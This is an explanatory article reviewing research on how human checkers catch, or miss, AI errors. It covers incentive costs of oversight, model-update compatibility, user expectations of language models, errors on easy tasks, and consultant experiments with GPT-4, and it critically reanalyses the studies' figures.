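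This doesn't refute Dell'Acqua's model, because untrained people are hardly better than chance at spotting lies and so lose little by trying less hard. The gap between the two detectors was also 35 points rather than 10, and large improvements are most likely to outweigh a rise in the miss rate.

Experiments with language models have also given mixed results. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks with one of 13 language models or none. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

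A later experiment under the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), covered more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. The quality of the models' own output rose steadily with computing power, but the quality of the work people did with them stayed flat. One explanation in the paper is that people stop once the work is good enough. This is different from missing errors, though either could keep an employer from getting better work out of a better model.

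None of these newer experiments found that stronger AI made the joint result worse. But they mostly measured average quality, so they are weak evidence about rare, serious errors.

### The cost of paying people to check

In Dell'Acqua's model, recruiters who stop checking act reasonably, because they save themselves effort while the employer bears most of the loss from mistakes. He suggests that stronger incentives might keep them alert. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School explained why such incentives can become very expensive as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

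Suppose a worker will check a document only if doing so raises their expected pay by at least 50 cents, and that checking catches 80% of the model's errors. The employer can't see whether the worker checks, so it pays a bonus for every document that turns out correct. Checking changes the outcome only when the model has made an error, so it raises the worker's expected pay by the bonus times 0.8 times the model's error rate q. If q is 5%, the bonus must be at least $12.50 per correct document. If q is 2%, it must be at least $31.25, and if q is 0.1%, at least $625. Nearly all of this money goes to documents that would have been correct anyway.

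Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/q. Random spot checks don't help, because checking an output that was correct anyway doesn't show whether the worker looked at it. More complicated rules, such as bonuses for reaching a target accuracy, may slow the growth, but the payment still rises without limit as q approaches zero.

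The proof assumes that the employer can't pay a negative amount, so it leaves out fines. A lawyer who may face sanctions for one made-up citation has a reason to check every page, even if the client pays nothing extra for it. The paradox is therefore most relevant to workers with little to lose, such as freelancers who label data, and less relevant to professionals who could lose their licences. The proof also assumes that people care only about money and effort.

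To get around the problem, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying workers a bonus for correcting them. If the employer plants an error in 5% of documents, a bonus of $12.50 per correction is enough in the example above, however rarely the model itself is wrong. This costs the employer only about 50 cents per document. The planted errors have to look real, so the researchers suggest reusing the model's past mistakes. They tested the scheme on simulated workers, who respond to bonuses exactly as the theory predicts. Real workers may not, and they might also resent being tricked, much as Bainbridge feared that operators would stop trusting a system with artificial failures.

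In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. When participants had to supply the right figure after flagging an error, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Making corrections easier might therefore do more than paying for accuracy. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, so it matters whom an employer picks as a checker.

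An employer facing these costs may decide that checking isn't worth paying for. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Bastani and Cachon find that a rational firm might delay adopting better AI, use it unchecked and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers another explanation, in which workers also misjudge how capable the AI is.

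A smaller bonus can make checking worthwhile if people know where the AI is likely to fail. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes this knowledge as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing the AI's work, and gives the example of a radiologist who knows which diseases the software reads well. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 documents, and 16 of them are in 100 documents that a reviewer can recognise as risky. The error rate among those 100 is 16%, so a bonus of about $3.90 per correct document would make checking them worthwhile, compared with $31.25 for checking everything. The 4 errors in the other 900 documents would get through unread. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious they are and whether the reviewer has identified the risky documents correctly.

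## What users expect a model to get right

A reviewer who checks only the risky documents has to know which ones are risky, and learns this mostly by seeing where the model fails. A new version can make that knowledge useless. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue that a more accurate version can make the team worse if it fails in places where users have learned to trust the model.

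*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter version of the paper, describes a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will soon return to hospital, so that she can enrol them in a costly support programme. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

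Suppose a clinician sees 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are elderly. The old model makes 50 errors, all on younger patients, and she catches 40 of them. The new model makes 20 errors, all on elderly patients, whose predictions she no longer checks. The joint failure rate doubles from 1% to 2% because she checks only younger patients, where the new model makes no errors. This isn't automation complacency, since she checks as much as she did before the update.

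### Scoring an update

Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both models get right) / (cases that the old model got right)

C ranges from 0, when the new model fails on everything the old model got right, to 1, when it makes no new errors. In the doctor's case, both models are right on 930 patients and the old one was right on 950, so C is 0.98. Despite this high score, the new model is wrong about one in ten elderly patients, a group the old model always got right. C reflects how many new errors there are, but not whether they are concentrated in one group.

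A user needs the new model to still be right in the cases where they trusted the old one and it was right. A developer with many users can't know which cases those are for each user, so the score covers every case the old model got right.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces compatible updates by training one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, for three prediction tasks and two kinds of model. They averaged the results over 500 runs. They measured performance as the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient who died, above a randomly chosen negative one.

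| Model and task | Old performance | New performance | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression, credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression, death in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network, reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network, credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network, death in hospital | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

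Every update improved performance, but each also broke about a quarter or more of the old model's correct predictions. In the worst case, the new model was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one got right. Scores this low are only possible with weak models. If two models are each right on 90% of cases, C can't fall below 0.89, even if all the new model's errors are on cases the old model got right. An update to a good model will therefore score high almost automatically, and the doctor's example shows that a high score can still hide a dangerous change.

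Ordinary training pays no attention to the old model. It minimises a loss L, which grows as the model puts less probability on the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty D, which they call dissonance:

new loss = L + λ·D, where D equals L if the old model was right on that case, and 0 otherwise

With λ at 1, an error on a case that the old model got right counts twice as much as an error on any other case. The developer can raise λ to make the update more compatible. On the three tasks, some increase in compatibility was possible with little loss of performance, but further increases led to larger losses. Training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, partly because the old model's confidence was poorly calibrated.

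A developer could instead tell users what has changed. Bansal and colleagues think this is worth doing but often impractical, since an update may change too many things to summarise and busy experts can't retrain after each one.

### What an update does to its users

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on people using a game in which online workers labeled 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct labels were random, so the only thing players could learn was when to trust Marvin. Accepting a correct label from Marvin earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Players could also press a "compute" button, which always gave the right label but earned nothing.

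Marvin was initially right 80% of the time and failed on a recognisable kind of object, such as blue squares. At that accuracy, a player who always accepts or always computes earns nothing on average. A player who knows exactly which objects Marvin gets wrong earns $3.20 per 100 objects.

Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, Marvin then failed only on some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares, and these players earned more than they would have without the update. For another group, Marvin also failed on objects it used to get right, and these players earned less than people who kept the 80% version. Their results dropped after the update and levelled off again as they learned the new pattern.

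The stronger AI led to a worse result than the weaker one, and the payoffs help explain why. In the worst case, all of Marvin's new errors are on objects where the player has learned to trust it. A player who keeps following the old pattern then earns $0.20 per 100 objects, down from $3.20 before the upgrade, while one who has learned the new pattern earns $3.40. A player who takes 20 objects to learn the new pattern loses 60 cents and would need another 300 objects to make it up, because the upgrade adds only 20 cents per 100.

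However, lower earnings don't necessarily mean more errors. A player who loses confidence after the update and computes everything from then on earns nothing but also makes no mistakes. In a hospital, someone who did the same would be slow and expensive but safe. The experiment also tests the effect of switching versions rather than of accuracy, because a player who had started with the 85% version would have had no old habits to unlearn.

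If the problem comes from switching versions, it matters how often people have to switch. Suppose someone gives a model 20 tasks each working day and gets a new version every two weeks. That person sees 200 outputs from each version. If 2% are wrong, they have four errors from which to learn where the model fails, assuming they notice them all, and they would have fewer with a more accurate model.

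Some patterns of failure are also harder to learn than others. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used the same game to compare equally accurate AIs that failed in different ways. Players earned more when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features. One player, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to overrule it on small red ones, then on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to realise that colour didn't matter.

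Players found irregular errors even harder to learn. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects in its weak category and 15% of the others, only about half the players chose the better action in any round, and they hardly improved with practice. This may be partly because accepting Marvin's label outside the weak category now earned only 1 cent on average, so players gained little by learning to trust it there. However, the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying. If some of them had tried but failed to learn the pattern, the game was harder than the results suggest.

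### Choosing which questions to ask

Marvin's players had to judge every object that came along. Chatbot users also decide which questions to ask in the first place, and they ask the ones they expect the chatbot to get right. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, argue that a model's performance in use depends on these choices. They define the deployed performance of a model f as

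Σₓ h(x|f)·t(x, f(x))

Here t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h(x|f) is the share of people's questions to this model that are question x. An ordinary benchmark uses a fixed set of questions instead, so a model that gets right every question that another model answers correctly can't score lower. Its deployed performance can still be lower, because people may ask the two models different questions.

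Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. The first can't do any other mathematics. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who works out that the first model can do only arithmetic will ask it only arithmetic, so its deployed performance, the share of the user's questions it answers correctly, is 100%. If the user concludes that the second model can do all mathematics and asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, its deployed performance is 67%, even though it is at least as good as the first model on every question.

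It is less clear whether that user is worse off. With 30 questions of each kind, the first model gives 30 right answers and no wrong ones. The second adds 30 right answers to calculus questions, but also 30 wrong answers. That is worse if the errors feed into the design of a bridge, but it may be better for a student who can look up the answers afterwards.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models of this kind, as long as the better one gets something wrong and the weaker one gets something right. In the proof, people ask the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right. So it shows that reversals can occur, but not how common they are.

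### Predicting what people will believe

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people form expectations of a language model. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

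For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change people's expectations about the other. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, has little bearing on skill at arithmetic. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages, each time training a program to predict which pairs would change people's minds and then asking more about those pairs. This gave them 18,972 judgements. They kept 492 of these for testing, and for each one they took the majority view of at least eight people.

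The best predictor of whether people would change their minds was BERT, a small language model from 2018, further trained on the survey. Given one pair where people changed their minds and one where they didn't, BERT ranked the first higher 81% of the time. The figure was 64% for GPT-4 when shown ten examples, and 60% for a simple rule based only on whether the observed answer was right. BERT predicted that people would revise their expectations more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

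People's expectations follow patterns that language models don't always fit. After seeing Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, get an economics calculation right, respondents became more confident that it would solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it failed. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle, then got a nearly identical puzzle wrong.

### The reversal at high stakes

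Vafa and colleagues then used BERT to simulate what people would expect of eight language models, and scored how well those expectations matched the models' answers. If b is the simulated belief that the model will be right, a question adds b to the score when the model is right and α·(1 − b) when it is wrong, where α sets the weight of wrong answers. They divided the total by its highest possible value, so scores run from 0 to 1.

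The weight α reflects the cost of mistakes. Someone for whom a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right one does good should use the model only if the chance that it is right is at least α/(1 + α). For α = 1 this threshold is 50%, and for α = 99 it is 99%. In the game with Marvin, a mistake cost four times what a correct answer earned, so the threshold was 80%. These are the scores for four of the eight models:

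| | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models and Alpaca, a small model built by Stanford researchers, had the worst. GPT-4 was still ahead at 90%, but at 99% it had the worst score and Alpaca had the best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can make people overconfident, so that people use them on questions the models can't answer.

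The gap at 99% is only 0.013, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. At that threshold, wrong answers count so heavily that the score depends almost entirely on them. If GPT-4 got a fifth of the questions wrong, that is about 100 questions. If the simulated beliefs on those questions had a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error would be about 0.01, nearly as large as the gap. All the models answered the same questions, which removes some of the noise, but the researchers give no margins of error for these scores. GPT-4 also ranked first at 50% and last at 99% on a second measure, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

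A bigger problem is that the score at 99% doesn't measure deployed performance. It is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, which was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. This resembles the share of errors that people catch, and it ignores how many errors the model makes. If Alpaca is wrong on 60% of questions and GPT-4 on 20%, and people let errors through in proportion to their belief that the model is right, then errors get through on about 36% of questions with Alpaca and 12% with GPT-4, which makes GPT-4 much safer by the joint failure rate.

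The score can also fall as a model improves even if people judge it sensibly. Someone who knows that a model is right 80% of the time, but can't tell on which questions, will expect it to be right 80% of the time even on the questions it gets wrong. That person's beliefs would give the model a score of about 0.22 at the 99% threshold. The same kind of beliefs about a model that is right 40% of the time would give it about 0.60. If the person's real threshold were 99%, they wouldn't use either model.

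The beliefs are also simulated, since no one in this comparison judged GPT-4 or Alpaca. The researchers used BERT to predict whether an expectation would change, and survey averages to decide what it would change to. Each simulated person had seen just one answer from the model, while regular users see hundreds. Marvin's players were also poor judges of Marvin at first, but they improved over dozens of rounds.

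A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids some of these problems by using people's own estimates. Respondents saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them, and estimated how likely the same source was to get another question right. When the source was a person, it was right more often on the questions where respondents gave higher estimates. This link was less clear for language models. The experiment is better evidence that people find it hard to predict where language models fail, but it doesn't show whether stronger models are harder to predict than weaker ones.

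### Newer models

All eight models in the comparison are several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated it with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which should help, but it's unclear whether people can predict those mistakes any better.

The closest recent evidence comes from a trivia tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), which paired 23 experienced players with 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions an agent could buzz in and answer for its team, and a wrong answer could lose points. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game. They knew the agents only by nicknames and had to learn from experience which ones to trust. One team muted an agent that had interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was "Christ".

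Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have with their agents left on. Those eight got 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have brought. But 73% of the decisions to mute came too late, when the agent might already have lost the team points. So experts who get feedback after every question can learn roughly which agents to trust, though they are slow to act on what they learn. The tournament doesn't test the reversal that Vafa and colleagues reported, because muting applied to an agent for a whole game rather than to particular questions, and the analysis didn't measure whether stronger agents misled teams more.

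### Less accurate models in more accurate teams

If people work better with a model that fails where they expect, a developer might be right to trade some accuracy for predictability. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) argues this for cases where a person either accepts the AI's recommendation or does the task alone. Its experiments used models trained to maximise the team's expected result, taking into account the person's skill and the penalty for mistakes. On real datasets, the most accurate model didn't always give the best expected result.

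In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) develop the idea with a different account of trust. They assume that people ignore the AI when they feel confident, and that when they are unsure, they follow it with a probability equal to the share of confident cases in which it agreed with them. An AI that often contradicts people when they feel confident therefore loses influence in the cases where they need help.

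Suppose people are right 40% of the time when they are unsure. One AI is right in 70% of those cases, but people follow it only half the time because it often contradicts them in other cases, so they end up right 55% of the time. They do better with a less accurate AI that is right in 65% of those cases, because they follow it 90% of the time and end up right 62.5% of the time.

Amin and colleagues tested this on photographs of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five breeds of dog, which they often confuse. They trained one model to agree with people where people are confident, another to be right where people are unsure, and a third, "behaviour-aware" model to do both. They also combined the first two by showing people the answer from whichever model was more confident about each picture. People working alone were right 65.1% of the time.

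| | AI accuracy | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree with people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to help where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Behaviour-aware model | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Combination of the two specialists | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The behaviour-aware model was about five points less accurate than the standard one, but the team using it was nearly two points more accurate. This is the study's clearest case of a less accurate AI making a better team. The combination raised team accuracy by six points, although both of its parts were less accurate than the standard model. But the combined advice was far more accurate than the standard model's, so this result doesn't show that developers should accept less accuracy. Agreement alone did harm, since the team with the agreeable model did worse than people working without AI.

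These teams were simulated too. Amin and colleagues based people's answers and confidence on 4,644 real judgements of 500 pictures, but they relied on their own assumptions about trust to simulate how people responded to the AI. They also stopped training the models early, at about human accuracy, so that people would still have something to contribute. A fully trained model might have left much less room for improvement.

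They assume that an AI does no harm by agreeing with a person's confident mistake, because the person would have ignored its advice anyway. That assumption looks doubtful. In another part of the trivia tournament, teams settled on an answer before seeing suggestions from two AIs. Gor and colleagues found that when a team's first answer was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team passed up the other AI's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. An AI that wins people's trust by agreeing with them may therefore make them less willing to accept a correction from someone else.

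## Model errors that do not follow human ideas of difficulty

Learning where a particular model fails takes time, so people often expect it to fail where a person would. Someone who can do calculus can nearly always add, so people don't usually check their addition. If AI models worked the same way, users could safely accept every answer on tasks people find easy and check only the rest.

Suppose a user gives a model 700 easy tasks and 300 hard ones, accepts all the easy answers, and catches 90% of the errors on the hard tasks. The model is wrong on 2% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones. All 14 easy errors get through, along with 12 of the 120 hard ones, so the joint failure rate is 2.6%. A new model is no better at the easy tasks but is wrong on only 10% of the hard ones. With this model, 14 easy errors and 3 hard ones get through, and the joint failure rate falls to 1.7%. Although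 the pair is safer, the miss rate doubles, from 19% of errors to 39%, because most of the errors that disappeared were ones the user would have caught.

The upgrade does harm if the user stops checking the hard problems too. Someone who watches the new model solve one hard problem after another may do this, much as the people in Vafa and colleagues' survey drew conclusions from a single answer. All 44 errors then go uncaught, and the joint failure rate rises to 4.4%.

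### Looking for a safe zone

The best-known study of this question is *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They compared older and newer models from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the openly developed BLOOM family. The models had to add numbers, solve anagrams, answer questions about geography and science, and convert information from one format to another.

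The researchers examined how far the models' failures matched what people find hard, a property called difficulty concordance. According to *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a news release from Universitat Politècnica de València, where several of them work, the models failed more often on harder tasks but made errors at every level of difficulty. Newer models had improved mainly on the hard tasks, which widened the gap between what people expected and what the models could do. In 2022, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had predicted that this gap might shrink over time.

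A prompt wording that worked well on complex tasks could still produce wrong answers on simple ones, so users couldn't assume that a prompt they had tested on hard problems was safe for easy ones.

The researchers also had people check the models' answers. Participants could tell which tasks were hard but often accepted wrong answers to them, even though they could say they weren't sure. Futurism reports that participants misjudged answers between 10% and 40% of the time. Josep Curto, who teaches business intelligence at the Open University of Catalonia, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) that these participants weren't experts. But people can miss any model's errors, so these misjudgments alone don't make the newer models less safe.

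### More right answers and more wrong ones

The newer models were more accurate than the older ones, but in one sense they also made more errors. When older models couldn't answer a question, they often declined or avoided it, while newer ones nearly always gave an answer. The word "less" in the paper's title refers largely to this difference. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, said that this means "more correct, but also more incorrect", as Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all* reports. People tend to decline more often as questions get harder, but the models didn't.

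Suppose an old model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and declines 35. A new one gets 65 right and 32 wrong, and declines 3. The new model is much more accurate, but it gives a wrong answer to 91% of the questions it doesn't get right, up from 42% for the old model.

Whether this makes the joint system worse depends on how well the person would do without help. A declined question does no harm by itself, because the person can see that there is no answer. Suppose people miss 30% of the model's wrong answers, and answer the question themselves when they catch an error or the model declines. If they always answer correctly, 7.5 of the 100 questions end up wrong with the old model and 9.6 with the new one. But if they get one in five of these questions wrong, the totals are 18.0 with the old model and 14.7 with the new one. A model that answers everything is therefore more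 likely to do harm when its users would have done well without it.

The study was already dated when it was published, because *Nature* had received it in June 2023. Pablo Haya, a computational linguist in Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that he had tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. He said it did significantly better on the problems GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, another outside expert, said that anagrams and long additions are unusually hard for language models, and that few people use chatbots for them.

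Zhou and colleagues posted dozens of examples of newer models making similar mistakes. In one, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". In another, the smaller o1-mini spent 103 seconds on a very hard question and answered it wrongly instead of declining. The researchers chose these examples to show that such failures still happened, so the examples are weak evidence of how common the failures are. The same is true of Haya's informal test.

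### Newer models on easy tasks

Larger tests of newer models show clear progress on easy tasks, but the models still make some errors. Leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and many researchers attributed the remaining 5% to mistakes in the test itself. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They took samples from 15 older benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one leading model got wrong. They corrected the answer key where it was wrong and removed questions that were ambiguous or made no sense. Faulty questions explained about half of the models' apparent errors on GSM8K, and the other half were real errors.

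They then tested two dozen models and versions that were current in January 2025. The table compares pairs of models from the same developer by their average error rates on the cleaned questions without images.

| Smaller model | Errors | Larger model | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.9% | GPT-4o (August) | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.9% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.0% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.2% |
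| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0% | Llama 3.1 405B | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small | 11.1% | Mistral Large | 3.5% |

In every pair, the more capable model made fewer errors on easy questions, often less than half as many. This is strong evidence against a general rule that better models improve only on hard tasks. OpenAI's o1 at its highest reasoning setting did best, with an error rate of 0.75% and no errors on 10 of the 15 benchmarks.

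Even a perfect score on one of these benchmarks doesn't establish a safe zone, because most of them had only 100 to 300 questions. A model that answers 200 out of 200 correctly could still have a true error rate as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions without a mistake. The difference between those error rates matters to someone who plans to stop checking the model's answers altogether.

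Some of the remaining errors would also be hard for a user to foresee. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events happened second, three of the models named the first event more than 85% of the time, while others had no trouble. Asked how many six-seat buses would carry 4,422 students, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided to get 737, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake more often when the right answer was a prime number or close to being one, and few people would think to check for that.

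Vendrow and colleagues relied on these benchmarks' general reputation for being easy. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, had a direct measure of what people find easy. They used 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles, in which players make words from seven letters and every word must include one particular letter. For each puzzle, they had the share of 10,000 players who found each word. They tested five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), along with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, and varied how long the models could reason.

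Between 83% and 91% of players found "data", "loll" and "acai", but the models missed them 94% to 98% of the time. Most of the configurations tested were Qwen3 models, but miss rates this high mean that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini usually missed these words too. Across all the words, the rank correlation between human and model difficulty rankings was between 0.28 and 0.42, where 1 means identical rankings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini found far more words overall than the Qwen3 models did and matched the human ranking better.

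Here too, more capable models matched human ideas of difficulty somewhat better. The human figures probably overstate people's ability a little, since players could use the newspaper's hints. Missing a word is also an omission rather than a wrong answer, and no model used a forbidden letter. But omissions can matter in a joint system, because a user who asks for a list of side effects can check every item and still not notice that an obvious one is missing.

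### Rewording and distraction

Sensitivity to wording has also changed since Zhou and colleagues' study, though the evidence is mixed. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, from late 2025, compares how often models follow an instruction with how often they follow it across ten closely related versions. For instructions about the number of words, GPT-5, the stronger model, fell from 96% to 88% under this stricter test, while Qwen3-32B fell from 83% to 40%.

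A larger model isn't necessarily less sensitive to how a prompt is worded. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) covers ten open models, each tested with five wordings on five benchmarks. The correlation between a model's size and how much its accuracy varied with the wording ranged from −0.24 on one benchmark to 0.47 on another. With only ten models, correlations this weak could easily arise by chance, so the results are best read as showing no clear relationship.

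Irrelevant information can also make models fail on problems they would otherwise solve. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a passage that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. The passage, typically 37 words long, lowered the share of correct answers by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

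Seventeen of the models reasoned at length before answering by default, 16 could do so but didn't in this test, and five had no such mode. The distraction lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 55.1% in models that reasoned by default, and from 44.3% to 30.4% in those with no reasoning mode. The difference between these losses wasn't statistically significant, and Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection. That is true of the drop itself, but the reasoning models were still right more often with the distraction than models with no reasoning mode were without it, so a user choosing between them would be better off with a reasoning model either way.

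Akimitsu also asked each model to rate how difficult the problems were. The distraction lowered scores by 17.6 points on the quarter of problems that the models rated easiest, and by 6.1 points on the quarter they rated hardest. Akimitsu suggests that a human reviewer would be least likely to check the easy ones. But the ratings came only from the models, and nobody asked people which problems they found easy. Part of the difference arises because a model can't lose points on a problem it never solves. This was true of 42% of the combinations of model and problem among the hardest-rated problems, and 14% among the easiest-rated. When Akimitsu excluded these combinations, the difference shrank.

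### Errors later in a long answer

A user might also check the first few claims in an answer and trust the rest if they hold up. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that this gets riskier as models grow, because a bigger model's errors multiply faster within a response. The study compared models of different sizes within three open families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo-3. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to leading commercial models.

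Chakrabarti estimated how often the models made unsupported claims at the start of a long factual answer and how much that rate rose by the end. The last column here combines the two estimates.

| Model | Unsupported at start | Relative rise | Unsupported at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 51% | 26% | 64% |
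| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 26% | 80% | 46% |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 32% | 40% | 45% |
| OLMo-3.1, 32 billion | 14% | 137% | 32% |

The bigger models make fewer unsupported claims than the smaller ones at both the start and the end of an answer. Chakrabarti calls them less reliable because their rate of unsupported claims rises much more in relative terms. Relative rises make models that start badly look better, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. A model that is wrong 63% of the time can't get more than 59% worse. The paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold increase in degradation, compares a model that started with a 14% error rate to one that started at 90% and so had almost no room to get worse.

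The finding still matters for anyone who relies on spot checks. In answers from the largest Qwen3 model, about one claim in nine is unsupported near the opening, but more than one in four are near the end. The smallest model's openings are a much better guide to the rest of the answer, and they have enough errors to show readers that they shouldn't trust any of it. Whether the larger model leads to worse outcomes depends on how much less carefully readers check after a good opening, which Chakrabarti didn't test.

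### The consultant experiment

All of these newer studies tested models on their own. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group to see what happens when people use a model on tasks it can and can't do. They call the uneven boundary of a model's abilities the "jagged frontier", and two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who led the study, also ran the recruiter experiment.

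The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to write good prompts. About half developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as dividing the market into customer groups and drafting a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 could do these tasks well. The rest advised a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. Their spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders held details that changed the answer. The researchers refined this case until GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone just pasted in the materials.

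| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 did better work, finished more of it and were faster. The weaker half gained more, but the stronger half also improved. On the brand case, those with GPT-4 were also faster, but their answers were correct about 19 percentage points less often on average. They didn't have to use its answer, and their results could affect their bonuses. If GPT-4 would have given nearly all of them the wrong brand, the miss rate was about 29% without the overview and 40% with it.

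The prompting overview didn't help consultants notice that GPT-4 was wrong, and may have made them less likely to notice. The drop from 71% to 60% is only significant at the 10% level, but the group with the overview also spent clearly less time on the case. The overview may have taught people how to get more out of GPT-4 without teaching them when to doubt it.

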